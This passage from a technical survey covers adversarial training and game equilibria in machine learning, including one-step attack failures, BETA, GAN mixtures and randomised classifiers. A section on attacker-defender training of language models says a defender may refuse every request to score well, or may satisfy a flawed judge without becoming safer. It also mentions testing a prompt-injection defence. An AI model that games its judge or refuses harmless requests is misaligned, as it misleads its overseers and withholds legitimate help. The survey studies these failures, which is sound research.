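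A different problem is that training can stall when the attack isn't a best response. For xy at x = 1, the attack y = 0 gives a slope of 0 in x, so x doesn't move, although the worst case |x| has slope 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that suboptimal attack points can stall training in this way.

### Classifiers that defeat the attack

The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss, adding only one gradient computation to each training step. When the loss is a linear function of the pixels, this finds the exact worst change. The classifier's weights determine how close to linear the loss is, so training can lower the measured loss by making the loss less linear, which causes the one-step attack to fail.

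Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attacker can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is 1 + δ. The slope at 0 is positive, so the attack picks δ = 1 and the loss is 2. Now suppose training changes the loss only very near δ = 0, making the slope there negative. The attack then picks δ = −1 and the training loss falls from 2 to 0, but the worst-case loss is still 2.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that single-step training therefore has at least two very different global minima when the network is flexible enough. At one, the classifier resists every allowed change. At the other, which they call degenerate, the one-step attack finds only harmless changes. They found the degenerate kind in a network called Inception v3 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training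 attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. These are the error rates when each pixel could move by 16 brightness levels out of 256:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

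The network appears highly robust to the attack used in training, but a small random step before the gradient step brings most of the errors back because it moves the image out of the distorted region around the original. On this network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker in general, causing 31.1% errors on another ordinary network, Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

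Mądry and colleagues saw a more extreme case on CIFAR10. Their wide network, trained on one-step attacks, correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of images altered by a one-step attack, and none of the images altered by a seven-step attack.

Tramèr and colleagues responded by taking some of the attacks from other networks with fixed weights, so the classifier can't weaken those attacks by changing its own weights. On two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the worst error under attacks computed on networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while the error on untouched images rose from 22.0% to about 24%. But attacks that used the new classifier's own gradients and added a random step or took several steps succeeded about as often as before. Fixed attacks remove the classifier's incentive to weaken the attack, but they also remove the follower's response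 to the leader, so the result is not a minimax solution.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also gain real robustness and then lose it later in the same training run. *SORA* (2026) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, as a sudden drop to 0% accuracy against multi-step attacks within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on one-step attacks classified 41.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a strong attack at its best checkpoint, but 0.00% at the end of training. The training loss doesn't show this failure because it measures only what the one-step attack finds.

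Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger; here the trigger is the attack's own pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights. These accounts may describe different parts of one process.

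The remedies that *SORA* lists include random starting points, larger random noise, penalties on abnormal attack examples, and step sizes that adapt during training. Random starts don't always suffice. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a random step before the gradient step, and it reached more than 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against a 20-step one. The size of the allowed changes probably matters, since Mądry and colleagues note that for small changes the loss is often close enough to linear for one-step and multi-step attacks to find similar examples.

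### Attacks that maximise the wrong loss

Even with a perfect search, the attack would maximise only a substitute for the attacker's real objective. The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, but the classification error jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives no gradient to follow. Trainers therefore use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

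Cross-entropy can be higher for an attack that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. One change to the image gives the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The cross-entropy is −log 0.4, about 0.92, for the first change and −log 0.45, about 0.80, for the second. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects the first change, although only the second fools the classifier.

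With two classes this can't happen, because the answer is wrong exactly when the correct class has a probability below ½. With more classes, some losses can occur with either a correct or a wrong answer. An answer with a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) is always correct, since the correct class has more than half the probability. With ten classes, an answer with a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) is always wrong, so the ambiguous losses lie between these two values.

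Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the usual form of adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness is too strong. A wrong answer always has a loss of at least log 2, so if some allowed change fools the classifier on an image, the worst-case cross-entropy for that image is also at least log 2. The share of images on which an attack can succeed is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by log 2. Minimising the worst case lowers this upper bound, provided that the attack finds the true maximum. But the bound can be loose, and the training may spend effort on images that no allowed change could turn into errors.

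### The non-zero-sum formulation

Robey and colleagues give the two players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin, the score of some wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and the classifier minimises cross-entropy at the change that the attacker finds:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, s + \delta^*, c)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \max_{j \ne c}\; \big(z_j(s + \delta) - z_c(s + \delta)\big)$$

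Here θ is the classifier's weights, s an image, c its correct class, L the cross-entropy and z_j the score that the network gives to class j before it converts scores into probabilities. The classifier is wrong exactly when the margin is positive. If the largest margin over all allowed changes isn't positive, no attack on that image can succeed. In the three-class example, the margins are log(0.3/0.4), about −0.29, and log(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, so the attacker now picks the change that fools the classifier.

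This is a leader-follower game whose two payoffs are not opposites, as in the GAN with the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. The classifier's guarantee still holds because the attacker's objective is positive whenever an error is possible. The share of vulnerable images is again at most the average loss divided by log 2. This bound is at least as tight as the old one because L at δ* never exceeds the worst-case cross-entropy.

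The algorithm, called BETA for "best targeted attack", works as follows on each image:

1. For every wrong class j, start a separate change δ_j and take T gradient steps that raise the margin of class j, projecting back into S after each one.
2. Keep the change with the largest margin.
3. Take a training step that lowers the cross-entropy at that change.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with changes to the images of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy under APGD, a gradient attack that adapts its own step size, for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that add terms to the loss. The number after each method's name is the number of attack steps.

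| Training method | Untouched images, best | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 10 | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA with ten steps is about as accurate under attack as standard adversarial training (44.32% against 44.36%) and somewhat more accurate on clean images. Its main advantage is at the last checkpoint, because the other methods suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then declines. Under a ten-step projected gradient attack, the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, while BETA's fell from 45.67% to 45.39%. Early stopping therefore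 gives most of the benefit without BETA.

Robey and colleagues take the result as a sign that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so ten steps of BETA use about 90 gradients where the standard attack uses ten, and no control run gave a cross-entropy attack the same number of gradients. With 1,000 classes, BETA would need 999 separate attacks per image. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) offers a rival explanation, also based on the game between the players, in which the drop in learning rate leads the classifier to start memorising features that don't survive an attack.

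There is better evidence that cross-entropy attacks miss some errors. Against the network that Robey and colleagues trained in the standard way, 40 steps of projected gradient left 45.91% accuracy and ten steps of BETA left 43.64%, though BETA again used more gradients. Changing the loss without running a separate attack for every class may not be enough. Mądry and colleagues also tried a loss by Carlini and Wagner that uses the gap between class scores. It left 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR10 after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy.

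When used to test trained classifiers, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks that uses more steps and several restarts. But an existing targeted version of APGD, also run for 30 steps, found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine models. BETA's advantage is simplicity, since it uses an ordinary optimiser without special step-size rules.

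Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, use a related idea and prove convergence. Their attacker maximises a lower bound on the classification error, which they obtain by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. With two classes, the reflected loss ranks attacks in the same order as cross-entropy, but it makes strong attacks easier to find. It keeps a strong gradient where the classifier is confidently right, which is where the attacker most needs a direction and where the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes. Their guarantee covers the whole training process for two-layer networks of any width, if the data are linearly separable.

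### Alternating best responses

Adversarial training can fail even with a perfect attack and the right loss if the trainer treats each attack as fixed for too long. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a two-class linear classifier. The classifier minimises a hinge loss, which is zero when an answer is correct by a sufficient margin, plus a penalty on the size of its weights. Each input feature has an average of μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the classes.

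If a feature has μ = 0.01 and a positive weight, and ε = 0.02, the best attack shifts class +1 down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01, and shifts the other class up by the same amount. A classifier trained to completion on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The best attack then reverses and moves the average of class +1 to 0.03, and the classifier returns to a positive weight. If the data contain many such features and the weight penalty is large enough, the weights never converge.

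A Nash equilibrium still exists. In it, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μ, so that its average is 0 in both classes, and the classifier gives it zero weight. The attacker can't gain by shifting the feature further, because its weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier. This classifier uses only features that survive the attack, and minimising the worst-case loss directly also gives the other features zero weight.

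They tested this on synthetic data with 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on untouched data and 0% under attack, while direct minimisation of the worst case reached 70% on both. On images of the digits 0 and 1, with changes of up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, alternating training reached about 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds and direct minimisation reached about 80%.

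Another of their experiments limits what this means for practice, because the two methods had similar accuracy under attack when the classifier took a single gradient step per attack. Taking two steps instead of one lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. One step is safe because of Danskin's theorem. While the weights are not zero, the best attack on every example with a positive loss is unique, so the first step follows the slope of the worst-case loss, but later steps against the same attack do not. Mądry and colleagues use the safe version, with one weight update per attack, although weights near zero can still jump back and forth across the kink, as x does in the example with |x|.

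*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* objects that the equilibrium results in this field rest on toy models, such as linear classifiers. The equilibrium also depends on the attacker being free to shift features that the classifier ignores. Balcan and colleagues note that if the attacker changes an example only when doing so alters the classifier's answer, the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The next section covers classifiers that randomise.

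### Games between language models

Attacks on a language model are texts, often written by another language model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the common practice as sequential, with prompts that make a model misbehave collected first and the model then trained on them. As in Balcan and colleagues' alternating scheme, each round of training uses attacks on an earlier model. The paper proposes training an attacker model and a defender model jointly in a game called AdvGame, in which each keeps adapting to the other. The aim is an equilibrium that reflects their long-run interaction. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also changes the opponent during training, using self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself.

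The payoff determines what an equilibrium guarantees. In a zero-sum game, where the attacker's reward is minus the defender's, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gets at least the equilibrium payoff against every possible attacker, which is what a safety team would want. But if the payoff penalizes only harmful answers, a useless defender that refuses every request can solve the game. This resembles the degenerate minimum of single-step training, since the defender gets a perfect score without learning what the trainer intended.

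AdvGame is a non-zero-sum game with separate rewards and weights for the two models, because their objectives differ but are not perfectly opposed. The defender can then earn reward for helping with harmless requests, but the game loses the zero-sum guarantee. For example, the defender might earn a reward of 3 against the attacker's preferred attack, while another attack would cut that reward to −10 but also earn the attacker less. The attacker has no reason to switch, so the pair can be an equilibrium even though the defender is vulnerable to anyone whose goals differ from the attacker's. BETA avoids this weakness because its attacker's margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. No comparable formula exists for a harmful answer, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* warns that judges which score answers one at a time are difficult to verify. A defender trained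 against a flawed judge may learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer.

Joint training also differs from deployment, where attackers can study a finished model for as long as they like. One attacker model's low success rate during training is therefore little evidence of how well the defender will resist them. A better test is to freeze the defender and let a new attacker search with a larger budget than in training. The test of *SecPO*, the defence against prompt injection from the first section, comes close to this. Its attackers had more tries than the search that produced the training attacks, and they succeeded on some tasks.

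## Solutions in which the players randomise

When a game has no Nash equilibrium, the players can choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's choices, while a pure strategy is a single fixed choice. If the min player draws x from a distribution μ and the max player independently draws y from ν, the payoff is the average

$$F(\mu, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\nu}\big[f(x, y)\big]$$

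A mixed equilibrium is a pair (μ*, ν*) with F(μ*, ν) ≤ F(μ*, ν*) ≤ F(μ, ν*) for every μ and ν. Each player may know the other's distribution but not the strategy drawn from it.

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. The function f need not be convex or concave, because F is linear in each distribution. For example, the payoff against an even mixture of two strategies is the average of the payoffs against each. This linearity makes F convex in μ and concave in ν, as the classical minimax theorem requires.

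Without bounds on the variables, a mixed equilibrium may not exist. In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y², the min player can choose −s or s by a coin flip. The average payoff is then at most −s², which has no lower limit as s grows, so there is no mixed equilibrium. If both variables must stay between −1 and 1, then at equilibrium the min player chooses −1 or 1 by a coin flip, the max player plays 0, and the average payoff is −1. The best fixed x is 0, with a worst-case payoff of 0, so randomising improves the min player's result by 1. This advantage disappears if the max player sees the result of the flip before choosing y, because the max player can then match x and get 2.

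### A matching game

As noted earlier, the payoff (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1, has no pure equilibrium. The worst case for x is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², so the best single x is ½, with a worst case of ¼.

If the max player flips a coin between 0 and 1, its average payoff is

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (1 - x)^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

which is lowest at x = ½. Against x = ½, the choices y = 0 and y = 1 both give the max player ¼, the most it can get. So x = ½ and the coin flip form a mixed equilibrium. The min player has no reason to randomise, since spreading x out only adds its variance to the payoff.

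GDA does not find this solution. From x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, with both step sizes at 0.1, both variables rise by 0.04 per step and the gap between them stays at 0.2. After ten steps y reaches 1, and the gap then shrinks by a fifth at each step as x approaches 1. At the limit (1, 1) the observed payoff is 0. The worst-case payoff for x = 1 is 1, which occurs at y = 0, but the max player stays at y = 1 because the payoff's slope in y is zero there.

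Noise can set the pair moving again. If it pushes y down to 0.99, the slope in y moves y further down and x follows. With equal step sizes, the gap stays at 0.01 and the pair takes about 500 steps to reach the other end, where it stops until noise sends it back. In the equilibrium, by contrast, the max player randomises between the two ends.

Two copies of y, each played with probability ½, are enough to achieve this. Suppose x starts at 0.4 and the copies at 0.3 and 0.6, and each copy follows its own slope. The lower copy moves to 0, the upper one to 1, and x to their average, ½. Copies that start at the same point stay together and behave like a single copy.

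### Mixtures of generators

A GAN with no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies can also have one in mixed strategies. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's example of such a GAN, the real samples are 2z and the generator produces wz + u, with w at most 1. If the generator keeps w = 1 and draws u from a normal distribution with variance 3, its samples have variance 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the data. A constant discriminator is then a best response, and neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The payoff is 0, compared with 0.80 for the best single generator.

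*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies how many neural-network generators a mixture needs. It assumes that a single generator can come arbitrarily close to producing any one image every time, so an infinite mixture of such generators can reproduce any data distribution. The proof draws T generators at random from that mixture. If the discriminator has p weights and T is proportional to p/ε², up to logarithmic factors, these generators and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than about ε by changing strategy. This many generators is enough because a network with p weights can compute only a limited variety of functions, so one sample can represent the infinite mixture well for all of them.

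Arora and colleagues also combined the mixture into one network with one more layer and roughly p² weights. This network runs all T generators on the noise, and a small selector picks one output at random and switches off the rest. This gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

The generator in such an equilibrium may still be poor. By a similar argument, a discriminator with p weights can't distinguish the real distribution from a list of about p/ε² samples drawn from it. A generator that has memorised such a list can therefore win the game.

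The number of generators is also impractical. With a million discriminator weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million. In their experiments, Arora and colleagues used five generators and five discriminators and trained the probabilities of using each, with a penalty to stop the probabilities from collapsing onto a few networks. These were the Inception scores on CIFAR-10 for DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, and for a Wasserstein GAN:

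| Model | Inception score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 ± 0.10 |
| DCGAN, five times the size | 7.34 ± 0.07 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 ± 0.09 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 ± 0.06 |
| Mixture of five Wasserstein GANs | 4.04 ± 0.07 |

The larger DCGAN, for which Arora and colleagues tried 27 settings, is a useful control for the mixture's extra weights. Those weights account for about a third of the mixture's gain. The scores are not evidence that the mixture was close to an equilibrium, and Arora and colleagues left open whether training converges to one.

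### Training over distributions

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead updated the whole distribution. At each round, every possible x and y becomes more or less likely according to how well it does against the opponent's current distribution:

$$\mu_{t+1}(x) \propto \mu_t(x)\,e^{-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu_t}[f(x,y)]}, \qquad \nu_{t+1}(y) \propto \nu_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}[f(x,y)]}$$

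After T rounds, the payoff of the averaged distributions is provably within a constant multiple of 1/√T of the equilibrium payoff. A version of the method that adds a trial step, as extragradient does, improves the rate to 1/T if the averages are exact.

The bound includes the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distribution, a measure of how much they differ. For (x − y)², the equilibrium puts all its probability on individual points, so its relative entropy to any smooth starting distribution is infinite and the theorem gives no rate. Replacing the equilibrium with a slightly spread-out approximation would make the bound finite but less accurate.

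A distribution over all the weights of a network is too large to store, so Hsieh, Liu and Cevher drew samples from it by adding noise to gradient steps. The full method must keep every past sample, and its total computation grows with the square of the number of iterations. Their practical version, Mirror-GAN, keeps only a running average of the weights and returns one generator and one discriminator.

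This last step can lose the benefit of a mixed strategy. In (x − y)², the max player's coin flip averages to y = ½, which is that player's worst choice against x = ½.

They compared images by eye because they considered the available scores unreliable. On 25 clusters in the plane, Adam placed the clusters slightly wrong and made them too narrow, while Mirror-GAN matched their positions and spread better. On photographs of bedrooms, Adam produced good images at first but noise after 100,000 iterations. Mirror-GAN was still producing reasonable images at that point, somewhat better than those from RMSProp, another adaptive optimiser. This is evidence that adding noise and averaging stabilise training, but we can learn little about a mixed equilibrium from a single averaged pair of networks.

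### Noisy gradient play can circle for ever

Another approach keeps many copies of each player. Each copy follows its own slope, averaged over all the opponent's copies, plus random noise. In the limit of infinitely many copies, this is gradient descent ascent on

$$F(\mu, \nu) + \varepsilon H(\mu) - \varepsilon H(\nu)$$

where ε is the strength of the noise and H is lower for more spread-out distributions, so both players are rewarded for spreading out. This modified game has exactly one mixed equilibrium. In 2024, Wang and Chizat asked whether the process always reaches it.

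It does not. The counterexample of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, is

$$f(x, y) = \alpha xy + g(y) - g(x), \qquad g(z) = \frac{z^2(6 - z^2)}{12}$$

At the equilibrium, by symmetry, each player splits its copies evenly between two groups, which lie near −√3 and √3 when the noise is weak. Without noise, a single pair (x, y) circles the origin at a distance between √3 and √6. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that if α is large enough, ε is small enough and the copies start close together near this cycle, they stay close together and keep circling forever.

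The cycle keeps pulling the copies together, so the noise does not spread them out. When the copies of x have average m, a copy's small deviation from m grows at the rate 1 − m². Over one lap of the cycle, m² averages at least 1.5, so deviations shrink overall. The copies therefore act like a single player, and averaging over many of them does not produce a mixture.

*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that mean-field Langevin descent-ascent converges exponentially fast from any start close enough to the equilibrium, when each variable is on a circle instead of a line. With N copies per player, the process reaches the equilibrium up to an error that shrinks as N grows, and stays that close for a time exponential in N. But if each copy is a network, N copies need N times the memory.

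Modified learning dynamics can converge even when the players start far from the solution. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponential convergence when the players follow a running average of past gradients and the noise strength stays fixed. Seo and colleagues also cite a proof of convergence for players that learn at sufficiently different speeds.

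### Randomised classifiers

Whether adversarial training has a pure equilibrium can depend on whether the attacker is penalised for shifting examples. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class problem where the payoff is the error rate and the attacker may shift each example by a limited distance. Without a penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every example towards the boundary, even when this doesn't change the classifier's answer, and the classifier's best response is to leave its boundary in place.

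If the attacker incurs a penalty of λ times the share of examples it shifts, with λ between 0 and 1, it will shift only examples that it can push across the boundary. This empties a strip on the positive side of positive examples, so the best classifier now labels that strip negative, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium exists with this penalty, or with one proportional to the distance of each shift.

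They also proved that a mixture can beat any single classifier h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best response to the attack on h₁. The proof requires α to exceed both λ and 1 − λ, so the mixture uses h₂ with probability below λ. An attack that fools only h₂ therefore gains less than the penalty λ for attacking. But the old attack still fools h₁ with probability α, so the mixture improves the payoff by less than λ. The guaranteed improvement is therefore close to zero when λ is.

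*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the cost and lets the attacker randomise too. In one case from the paper, half the examples are negative and lie at 0, and the other half are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each example by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −½ positive, and another labels only points above ½ positive. The attacker can make either classifier wrong on every example. If the defender chooses between them by a coin flip, the attacker can still fool both on every positive example but only one on each negative example, so the expected error falls from 1 to ¾.

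The attacker must also randomise. If it always moves the negative examples to 1, the defender can use the first classifier alone and cut the error to ½. When both players randomise, neither can gain by changing its strategy. However, the mixture improves only on the two classifiers it contains. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an error of ½ whatever the attacker does.

Meunier and colleagues proved that the order of play doesn't matter when the defender chooses a distribution over classifiers and the attacker a distribution over shifts of the examples, so approximate mixed equilibria exist. For this to hold, the loss must be bounded and take the higher value wherever it jumps as the example changes. A loss that counts errors meets these conditions for continuous networks if ties count as errors. An exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the defender has finitely many classifiers.

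Their training method attacks the current mixture, updates one of its networks, and periodically adjusts the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of two to four ResNet-18 networks were just over one percentage point more accurate on attacked images than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight with three and twelve with four. For each setup, they reported the better of two runs.

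### Attacks that average over the randomness

Pinot and colleagues measured a much larger gain. They adversarially trained one network on CIFAR-10, then trained a second in the ordinary way on attacks against the first. Their mixture used the second network 20% of the time. Under a 100-step attack, accuracy was 42% for the first network alone and 55% for the mixture. The attack on the mixture maximised the average loss of the two networks, weighted by their probabilities.

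That attack can miss changes to the input that would work. Suppose an input is the point (0.9, 0.9), one classifier is right when the first coordinate is positive, and the other is right when the second is positive. The attacker may move the point by a distance of 1. Moving it along one axis to (−0.1, 0.9) fools one classifier, so the attack works half the time. Following the average gradient moves it diagonally to about (0.19, 0.19), which fools neither.

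Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the averaging attack can fail in this way and designed one called ARC that targets the networks one at a time. It keeps a change only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' mixtures and measured accuracy under attacks of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, or 4 for ImageNet:

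| Dataset | Single network | Mixture, averaging attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixture appears more robust than the single network under the averaging attack, but it is less robust under ARC on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture under ARC always used the first network. These results remove the experimental support for Pinot and colleagues' method but don't affect their theorem, which concerns exact best responses. Meunier and colleagues measured their one-point gain before ARC existed, and it may disappear under that attack.

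Mixtures may still help. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this, and proposes a training method based on boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time.

Randomised defences are also vulnerable to repeated attempts, which the equilibrium payoff doesn't account for because it is the expected payoff for a single draw. If the defender draws a new classifier for each query, an attack that works half the time has a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

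### One network in place of a mixture

A single deterministic classifier may be able to replace a random one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes several random draws in advance and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. If the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, the vote's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the random classifier. The draw no longer needs to be hidden, but each prediction requires running all the classifiers instead of the one network that a random mixture runs.

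*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) applies a similar idea to both players in games between networks. It assumes the payoff is linear in each network's output function, as in a Wasserstein GAN. A small mixture can then approximate an equilibrium, and one larger network can compute that mixture.

These constructions show that a large network can act as a mixture, but not that gradient training will produce one that does. Arora and colleagues' larger DCGAN had about as many weights as the mixture of five, yet it scored 7.34, below the mixture's 7.72. Its architecture may have made a mixture hard to represent, since the folding construction needs a selector that ordinary convolutional networks lack.
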